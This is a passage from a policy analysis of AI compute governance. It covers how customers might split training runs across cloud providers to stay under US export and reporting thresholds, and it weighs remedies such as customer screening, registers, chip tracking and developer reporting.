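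The largest companies are now paying for fast connections between sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, large AI clusters now typically have more than 100,000 AI chips and can need more space, power and cooling than a single data centre can provide. Google has designed a network called Virgo to run a whole campus as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing routers and optical equipment for sites further apart. Better equipment does not remove the time signals take to travel through the fibre, and AI chips are speeding up faster than the connections between them.

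Epoch AI has also examined training across multiple sites as a way around electricity shortages. It sketched a 10-gigawatt training run at about two dozen American sites connected by some 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and concluded that this was possible without a large increase in training time or cost. That run would need a purpose-built network, which a customer renting from 43 unrelated providers would not have. If a network did make the sites work as one, they would also count as linked under almost any reading of the remote-access rule.

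### Training with less communication

A customer without such a network can try to make the copies communicate less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy for hundreds of steps without exchanging data with the others. The sites then average their copies' changes since the last shared version, use the average to update that version, and continue training from there.

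In the tests, eight groups of chips exchanged data 500 times less often than in ordinary training, and the resulting models performed about as well. The largest had about 400 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Meta's model. If Meta's model were trained with an exchange every 500 steps, the groups would exchange data about every 50 minutes, and each 65-second exchange would take up only 2 per cent of the time.

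In 2025 the same group published a version called Streaming DiLoCo, which sends the model in parts while training continues and shortens the numbers it sends to four bits. For Meta's model this would cut each exchange from 810 gigabytes to about 200. Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested DiLoCo with up to eight copies and models of up to 10 billion parameters. Using more copies reduced quality somewhat, but less so for larger models. That is encouraging for training large models this way, although a run at 43 sites would need at least five times as many copies as they tested.

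The table compares two training runs spread across the internet with two by large companies across their own or their suppliers' data centres. The totals for the first two are calculated from model size and the amount of training text.

| Model | Where it was trained | Approximate FLOP | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | Up to 14 servers on three continents | 6 × 10^22 | 83% of the time spent computing |
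| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | Independent contributors' servers, over the internet | 5 × 10^23 | About 94% of the time spent computing |
| Gemini Ultra (Google, 2023) | Several Google data centres | 5 × 10^25, by Epoch AI's estimate | 97% of the time making progress |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | Several data centres | Above 10^26, by outside estimates | Not published |

Prime Intellect, a start-up, reported that its efficiency rose from 83 to 96 per cent when all the servers were in the United States. Google's figure measures time lost to all kinds of interruption, so it is not directly comparable with the first two. Covenant-72B's developers described it in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind, though a larger one may have followed. Covenant-72B used only about 0.5 per cent of 10^26 FLOP.

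Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-wide runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest frontier runs, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the computing power of internet-wide runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years. Five years is a long time to extrapolate from a few small projects, which could grow quickly at first because they started from almost nothing.

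These runs show that the method works over ordinary connections, but runs this small would stay well below the legal limit without it. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of about 1.8 million. A company from a restricted country could rent that many H100s at one large foreign site without approaching the limit.

If the 43-site run lost as much time to communication as INTELLECT-1 did, it would need 52 sites and about $43 million more in rent. At Covenant-72B's efficiency, it would need 46 sites and about $12 million more. A well-funded developer could afford either. But these figures cover only the time lost to communication. The developer would also have to negotiate dozens of contracts, make different providers' machines work together and deal with more frequent failures, and the model might learn less from each operation. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a run of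 this size under such conditions.

### Work that divides easily

Much of an AI developer's work, including answering users' requests, doesn't require constant communication between sites. A developer can test 20 training methods on 20 small models in different places and compare the results afterwards, or have copies of one model write practice problems at several sites and collect the text later. Splitting this work requires little beyond extra contracts and time to copy models and data.

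This work accounts for a large part of developers' spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, most of it on research and development. Only a minority of that research and development spending paid for the final training runs of released models.

Training through trial and error falls in between. The model can attempt problems on machines almost anywhere, as long as each site regularly receives an updated copy of the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way in 2025. Contributors around the world generated the attempts, and a central group of machines used them to update the model.

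The two US measures treat this kind of work differently. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider whose machines only generated the attempts could have argued that no model was learning from data on them. The remote-access limit covers those machines whatever they are used for. But it applies site by site, so a restricted-country company could use 757 H100s for generation at each of ten unlinked sites, 7,570 in all, with almost no loss of efficiency. The limit therefore hinders a single large training run more than it hinders the inference and experiments that BIS also wants to restrain.

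### How banking law deals with split transactions

US banking law addresses a similar problem. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a customer with $30,000 might make four deposits of $7,500 to avoid a report. A bank must therefore treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day, even if they take place at different branches.

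This does not help when the customer uses several banks or waits a day between deposits. At first, some courts found that such customers had broken no law. In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), a federal appeals court in Boston reversed the conviction of a man who had bought $100,000 in cashier's cheques through a series of smaller purchases. The bank had the duty to report, and he had no duty to tell it that the purchases were related.

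Congress closed this gap in 1986 by making it a crime to "structure" transactions to evade the report. The ban covers transactions at one or more institutions, so the customer commits an offence even if no bank has to file a report. A basic offence carries up to five years in prison. Banks must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including those that seem designed to avoid the cash report. Both kinds of report go to the same Treasury bureau.

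Like banking law before 1986, the 2024 proposal did not explicitly ban splitting. IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind it, makes it unlawful to cause someone else to break a regulation. But if a customer split a reportable run across ten providers and none of them knew, none would have failed in its duty, and the customer could have argued that it had caused no violation. The department could have explicitly banned splitting in a final rule. It could also have required each provider to ask whether the customer was using others for the same run.

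The remote-access rule is part of the export regulations, which forbid acting "with intent to evade" them. The Shanghai company with chips in Norway and Japan would reply that it had only done what the rule allows. BIS chose to count each site separately unless it was linked to others, and staying within a limit is not obviously the same as evading it. This argument wouldn't work under the banking law, because Congress expressly prohibited the splitting itself. BIS would have a stronger case if the company had lied to the operators about its plans.

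A ban on splitting computing work would have to depend on intent, because large developers routinely use several clouds. OpenAI, for example, rents from CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle. Buyers may spread their work because no single provider has enough chips, or to get a better price or guard against outages. Intent is easier to judge with cash deposits, since few people have a commercial reason to deposit $9,900 every day, just under the $10,000 US reporting threshold.

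Even so, the banking rules have harmed people who had done little wrong. The IRS used them to seize money from small businesses that had repeatedly deposited less than $10,000. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these investigations and found that most of the money came from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A rule for computing power could produce similar mistakes if it treated using several providers as suspicious in itself.

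The period would also be harder to choose. A business day works for cash transactions, but a training run takes months, and a developer may resume training an old model a year later. A longer period would catch more split runs but would also combine largely unrelated projects. Each provider's total would still be incomplete unless providers had some way to share information.

### Has anyone done it?

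There appears to be no public record of a company splitting work among providers to stay below a computing threshold. This is only weak evidence that companies wouldn't do it, because until recently they had no reason to. The training report requirement never took effect, and before the remote-access rule a Chinese company could apparently rent all its chips at one foreign site, which was cheaper and simpler than using several.

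A buyer who splits work across providers might also go unnoticed. Each provider would see an ordinary customer of moderate size, and no authority collects figures on rentals below the thresholds. Chip suppliers may be best placed to notice, since a few companies supply a large share of the market and now have to ask foreign data centres how they screen their customers. But the rule does not require suppliers to add up one customer's use at unlinked sites.

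Buyers are more likely to split medium-sized rentals than runs of 10^26 FLOP. ByteDance's subsidiary could replace the 2,304 B200 chips it rented from Nscale with the same number spread across seven unlinked sites, as long as it was not the main user of any of them. Using seven sites would be inconvenient for training a large model but hardly a problem for inference. Companies with similar rentals now have a reason to consider splitting them, because the data centres they use will soon need a licence to continue as before.

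## What have researchers and legislators proposed to close the gaps?

The best-known academic proposals would require cloud providers to check the few customers able to train the largest models. The researchers expected a handful of big American companies to serve nearly all of those customers, so the proposals barely cover small sellers. Later papers and several bills offer ways to reach more of the market, but most address only one gap. Location checks on chips, for instance, would help find smuggled hardware but wouldn't reveal who is renting it.

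### Screening only the largest customers

The 2024 proposed rule would have covered every foreign account, however small, but no American customers. A few months earlier, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had proposed requiring US providers to screen only those customers, American or foreign, whose total use of computing power passed a high threshold.

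Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models, with regular reviews by government and industry. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold in the October 2023 order. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set alerts at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of Egan and Heim's threshold. If that threshold were 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a customer using 2,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would trigger the first alert after almost five months and reach the threshold after nearly ten. If the customer had not passed the checks by then, the provider would cut off its access.

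The checks would go further than those in the 2024 proposal. Providers would collect the names of directors and board members, the purpose of the work, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, home address and government ID number. They would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because the board had significant ties to a country of concern or the source of funding was unclear. The check on board ties might have flagged the Delaware subsidiary of the widely held Chinese company.

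A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme and could order a provider to suspend a customer. Egan and Heim opposed a general ban on Chinese customers, because a provider can end a rental at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip.

They expected the scheme to affect "only a small number of customers for a small number of US compute providers", and named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples of companies with the resources to comply. They made no separate arrangements for small providers, presumably because they assumed those providers would fall below the threshold. That assumption no longer holds. The 2,304 B200 chips that Nscale rented to ByteDance's subsidiary could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in about 16 weeks, yet Nscale's revenue in 2025 was only $33 million. A US company of that size would need the full screening procedure for a single customer.

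Egan and Heim also drew a lesson about enforcement from banking. American regulators hardly enforced the cash-reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. If a Commerce Department unit watched only the hyperscalers, neoclouds might ignore the rules as most banks did before 1985.

### Giving providers four roles

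Heim and colleagues developed the idea in 2024 by describing four roles for a provider. As a securer, it protects customers' models from theft. As a record keeper, it records who used which machines. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and what they say they are running. As an enforcer, it restricts or ends service to customers who break the rules.

Verification would begin with a list of the hardware configurations that could efficiently train a frontier model. The provider would identify any customer who wanted one and ask them to declare how they intended to use it. It would then compare the declaration with an automated guess based on power draw, network traffic and similar records, and investigate if the two disagreed or the guess was uncertain. For example, the provider would question a customer who declared that 10,000 chips were for answering users' requests if the chips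 constantly exchanged data with each other but hardly any with the internet.

The authors wanted these checks to cover American customers too, so officials could compare a provider's records with a developer's own reports. They thought this would probably require new legislation, because the emergency powers law behind the 2024 proposal applies only to dealings with foreigners.

Heim and colleagues also described the cloud industry as consolidated, but they worried more that new duties could keep small companies out of the market and strengthen the hyperscalers. They suggested that US agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could help by setting technical standards and supporting open-source tools.

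Heim and colleagues thought developers would struggle to evade the rules by splitting a training run among providers if the threshold were just above the computing power used to train the largest existing models. If the next generation needed ten times as much, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold. The researchers doubted that anyone could find so many suitable providers, let alone use them unnoticed.

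This argument works well for the leading developer but poorly for those behind it. A developer whose run is just over the threshold needs only two providers. Finding ten is also easier now than in early 2024. Nscale's B200s alone could do more than a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. As a partial remedy, Heim and colleagues suggested monitoring the speed of the chips a customer rents as well as the total work done. That would expose a customer who moved a half-trained model from one provider to the next, since each provider would see a cluster fast enough for a reportable run.

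In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a form of cloud screening. Operators of very large clusters would have had to identify any customer, American or foreign, who rented enough computing power to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, and be able to shut down that customer's machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Even if he had signed it, it would not have applied to most neoclouds, because it covered only clusters that met the speed threshold in the October 2023 order.

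In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) mainly added a proposal for an international register to track the chips themselves. They too assumed a concentrated market, writing that AWS, Microsoft and Google owned most of the data centres outside China that could train large models. A register would be more useful if that assumption were wrong, because it could reveal large owners unknown to regulators.

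### What later work disputes

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 technical mechanisms. Ansari considered customer screening straightforward for a single provider but difficult across several, because a rejected customer can divide the work among other companies or countries. Automated guesses about a customer's work also become less accurate when the customer splits training across providers.

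Ansari was more optimistic about the October 2023 order, saying it showed that reporting by cloud providers was "operationally feasible". That is an overstatement, since the 2024 proposal apparently never became binding and no provider has had to file a report under it.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), which is about improvements that come from how people use a finished model, makes a different criticism. It questions whether monitoring cloud customers would be legal or commercially viable at the necessary scale. It adds that running a model for misuse may not take enough computing power to stand out. On privacy, it relies on ITIF's comments on the 2024 proposal, which concerned checks on every foreign account.

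The privacy objection is weaker when a scheme covers only a few large companies. Heim and colleagues note that European data protection law protects individuals and puts fewer limits on information about companies. But the checks Egan and Heim propose would collect owners' home addresses and identity numbers, which are personal data, so a European customer could still object.

Some recent work still describes the market in terms of the large cloud companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as its examples of providers. It would link screening to licences, so that only approved customers could obtain enough computing power to train a frontier model. Inspectors would check providers' customer records and usage logs.

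### Adding up one customer's use

The most direct remedy for splitting a run among providers is to combine their records. Each provider would report a customer's identity number and total computing power to a central register, which would add up the figures for each customer. Suppose providers had to report every customer above 10^24 FLOP, about what 325 H100s can do in 90 days. If a developer split a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among ten providers, all ten would report it, and the register would show the full total. To avoid being reported at all, the developer would need more than 100 providers.

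Egan and Heim preferred that providers share information with each other, and Heim and colleagues supported this too. One technique, private set intersection, lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The providers could then look more closely at those customers, many of whom would be innocent.

Competition law is one obstacle, because it can restrict what rivals tell each other. Egan and Heim were somewhat reassured by a 2014 statement from American competition authorities that companies could properly share information about cyber threats. Customer lists and purchase volumes are more commercially sensitive than warnings about hackers, so providers would want explicit permission from regulators or Congress. A government register would avoid most of this problem, because providers would report to an official body instead of each other.

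Sastry and colleagues warn that a register pooling information about large training runs would attract commercial and foreign spies. Staff who left the regulator for a developer could also take valuable knowledge with them. The register could collect only identities and monthly totals of computing use, without code or data, but a rival who saw those totals could still tell roughly when a company was training its next model.

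Neither version works if the customer uses ten different names. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would make it easier to identify who owns shell companies. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the register, so it won't help a provider trace the owners of a Delaware company. Providers would have to find common owners themselves, and a determined customer could use nominees to conceal them.

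Microsoft publicly supported KYC for advanced AI clouds in 2023, but supporting KYC is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to share customer records. A register would also do little to strengthen the remote-access rule unless BIS changed the limit, which lets a company use several unlinked foreign sites.

### Screening through the chip sellers

The remote-access rule makes chip sellers ask foreign data centres how they screen customers. Congress could extend this requirement to data centres in the United States, where BIS has no export to regulate. A neocloud in Virginia would then have to show its supplier the same records as one in Norway, so a Shanghai company would gain nothing by renting in Virginia instead.

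The idea of using chip supply this way predates the rule. According to Egan and Heim, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, proposed in 2023 that the United States sell its best chips only to buyers who accepted minimum safety standards. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers might have to follow oversight rules to keep buying advanced chips. This approach is attractive for a regulator because a few companies design and sell most of these chips, while nobody has a reliable count of the cloud providers that rent them out.

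The main objection also stems from that concentration. Nvidia sells chips to neoclouds but also offers cloud computing itself, and it appears in Egan and Heim's list of providers. If Nvidia had to examine its buyers' customers, it would gain commercially valuable information about its competitors. It might also refuse to sell to small neoclouds because checking their records wasn't worth the effort.

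Heim and colleagues raise the possibility of licensing compute providers, which could address much of this. A regulator or independent auditor would inspect the neocloud's screening procedure, and Nvidia would only have to confirm that the licence was valid. Some sellers would still fall outside the chain. Google and Amazon design many of their own chips, so they would be checking themselves, and a marketplace host who bought second-hand hardware might never deal with an authorised supplier.

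### Registering and locating chips

Sastry and colleagues describe a register to which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an advanced chip. Auditors could check whether a chip was at its recorded location, and each chip might carry a physical identifier that is hard to copy. Making unregistered chips in secret would be difficult because very few factories can produce advanced chips.

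A register could also help officials find providers that failed to file required documents, such as the yearly certificate in the 2024 proposal. If a company in Texas had bought 5,000 H100s and filed nothing, officials would know to contact it. The loss of privacy would depend on how small an owner the register covered. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting the register to certain chips or large volumes, which would exempt most people who rent out home graphics cards.

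Congress is considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have a mechanism to detect illegal diversion. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It has support from both parties and from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

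The bill was not law in mid-November 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. The committee's version would give the Department of Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose from several methods, including inspections, company declarations and signals from the chip itself. With signals, the time a chip takes to answer a server at a known location sets an upper limit on its distance from that server.

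The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in this being true, and he says the company put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Even so, the association's objection is hard to apply to the whole bill, because inspecting a data centre and counting its chips is not new.

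Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects on more practical grounds to the "periodic" inspections in the committee's text. An operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move things beforehand. Random visits would be harder to prepare for.

Location checks do very little about renting, however well they work. The B200 chips that ByteDance's subsidiary rented were in Norway, where Nscale had said they were, and a location signal would only have confirmed that. The bill also covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not affect rentals of chips in the United States. It would mainly help BIS by making it harder for an operator to disguise smuggling as a rental, or to claim that missing chips were sitting idle.

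A second bill might reach hidden customers more directly. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give people who report illegal chip exports between 10 and 30 per cent of any resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on it when that report was published. Since the remote-access rule is part of the export regulations, the reward could plausibly extend to an engineer who revealed that a data centre was concealing a Chinese customer. Egan and Heim had suggested a similar reward for reporting violations of their scheme.

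Chips that counted their own operations would provide much better evidence about training. Ansari reports that the H100 already has operation counters, but they exist for debugging, and a customer with access to the chip's software could tamper with them. Secure versions would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Someone would still have to work out which chips the same customer had used.

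### Matching rules among allies

If allied countries adopted the same customer checks, a developer would gain less by leaving an American cloud for a European one. Egan and Heim proposed starting with Japan and Europe, which by one estimate has about a quarter of the world's data centres. In the longer term, they wanted a counterpart to the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries that fail to meet its banking standards.

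Feldgoise and Dohmen had advised BIS to wait for allies before requiring training reports from American clouds. Heim and colleagues suggested a way to make such reporting more acceptable. An American cloud with a French customer, for example, would report to the French government, which would agree to share some of the information with the US government. The customer would then answer mainly to its own authorities, though it might still worry about what they passed on.

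Heim and colleagues expect some governments to keep their rules loose to attract data centres, much as Ireland attracted companies with low taxes. As a possible answer, they suggest a "club" whose members would get advanced chips only if they enforced the rules. They acknowledge that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead in making chips.

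Congress is considering a similar approach for chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions before the United States applied its own rules to their companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The bill does not cover rented computing power. Such a deadline might produce restrictions on a few equipment makers, but customer screening also needs a regulator in each country that can inspect many providers, and five months would be very little time to set one up.

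### A shared service for small providers

A small neocloud could pay a specialist to check documents, trace owners and compare names with official lists. If several neoclouds used the same service, it could check a Singapore company once and share the result with all of them. No detailed public plan for such a service seems to exist, although the 2024 proposal took a step toward one by letting American resellers adopt their supplier's screening procedure.

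Most of the savings from sharing checks would come from complicated corporate customers. The Department of Commerce assumed that an ordinary account would take 20 minutes to check, so sharing those checks would save little. Tracing a company's shareholders through three countries can take days. Marketplaces would benefit as well, because a host with eight GPUs can't realistically do that tracing.

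Providers would first want to know who is liable if the service makes a mistake. One possible answer comes from American banking rules, which let a bank rely on identity checks by another regulated financial institution if the arrangement is reasonable and that institution certifies its procedures every year. The bank is then not responsible for the other institution's failures. A similar rule could protect a marketplace host that relied on the platform's identity checks, if the government supervised the platform.

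A shared KYC service could still be too expensive. Singapore's financial regulator tried to build one with banks and shelved it in 2018 because it would have cost more than expected. A service for computing power would be simpler if it covered only large customers, but its costs would be spread over fewer checks. Hyperscalers, which have their own compliance departments, would have little reason to pay for it.

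A shared service could detect some splitting without a separate register, because its records would show if the same company applied to ten neoclouds in a month. The neoclouds might not want this, and they would have to agree to this use of their customers' information. The service would also become as tempting a target for thieves as the register.

### Reports from developers

A government can also get information from the company that trains the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. A developer whose model is classified this way must also assess and reduce serious risks.

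California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, puts similar duties on large developers. Neither law includes the customer screening by cloud providers that California's vetoed bill would have required.

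These thresholds count all the computing power that went into a model, so a developer cannot avoid them by splitting a run across ten neoclouds, using a foreign cloud or training in its own building. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training through trial and error), which a cloud provider may not recognise as part of the same model. The European threshold is low enough to include projects that need only a medium-sized provider. Nscale's 2,304 B200s could reach it in about eight weeks.

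As Ansari points out, governments depend on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. A company can hide a training run by not reporting it. Penalties deter developers with business to lose in Europe or California, but a Chinese company that sells nothing there has much less to fear.

Cloud records could provide the missing check on what developers report. If a provider saw 30,000 chips running a single job for three months and the developer had reported nothing, the regulator would have a reason to ask why. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to help verify reports in this way. This role suits providers better than being the only source of reports, because they can confirm that a claim is implausible more easily than they can work out the size of a whole run.

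Ansari also reports that Erben and colleagues propose raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that covers only the leading models will, after 20 months, cover models trained with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Raising the threshold would spare smaller developers, but it would also exempt many of the runs that a customer can place with one neocloud, and regulators know least about those runs.

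Developer reporting does not enforce limits on who may rent chips. A company from a restricted country could report its model accurately while using more computing power than BIS allows, and a hacker who rents one machine has no model to report.

### Which sellers each remedy would reach

The ratings below are judgements about how much each remedy would add to current American rules, assuming that governments enforced it.

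| Seller | Combined customer records | Screening by chip sellers | Chip register or location checks | Matching allied rules | Shared screening service | Developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler | Much | Some; several design their own chips | Little | Little | Little | Much, for large training runs |
| US neocloud | Much | Much | Some; a register could find unknown providers | Little | Much | Much, for large training runs |
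| GPU marketplace | Some, if the platform identifies renters | Little for small hosts | Little for home graphics cards | Some, for foreign hosts | Much | Little; few renters train models this large |
| Foreign cloud with US-controlled chips | Little, unless its government takes part | Little; the duty already exists | Some, against smuggling | Much | Some | Some, if the developer sells in Europe or the US |
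| Foreign cloud with other chips | Little, unless its government takes part | None | None | Some, if its government joins | Little | Some, if the developer sells in Europe or the US |
| Inference provider | Little, unless the register counts model output | Little | None | Little | Some, for business customers | Little; the reports cover training |
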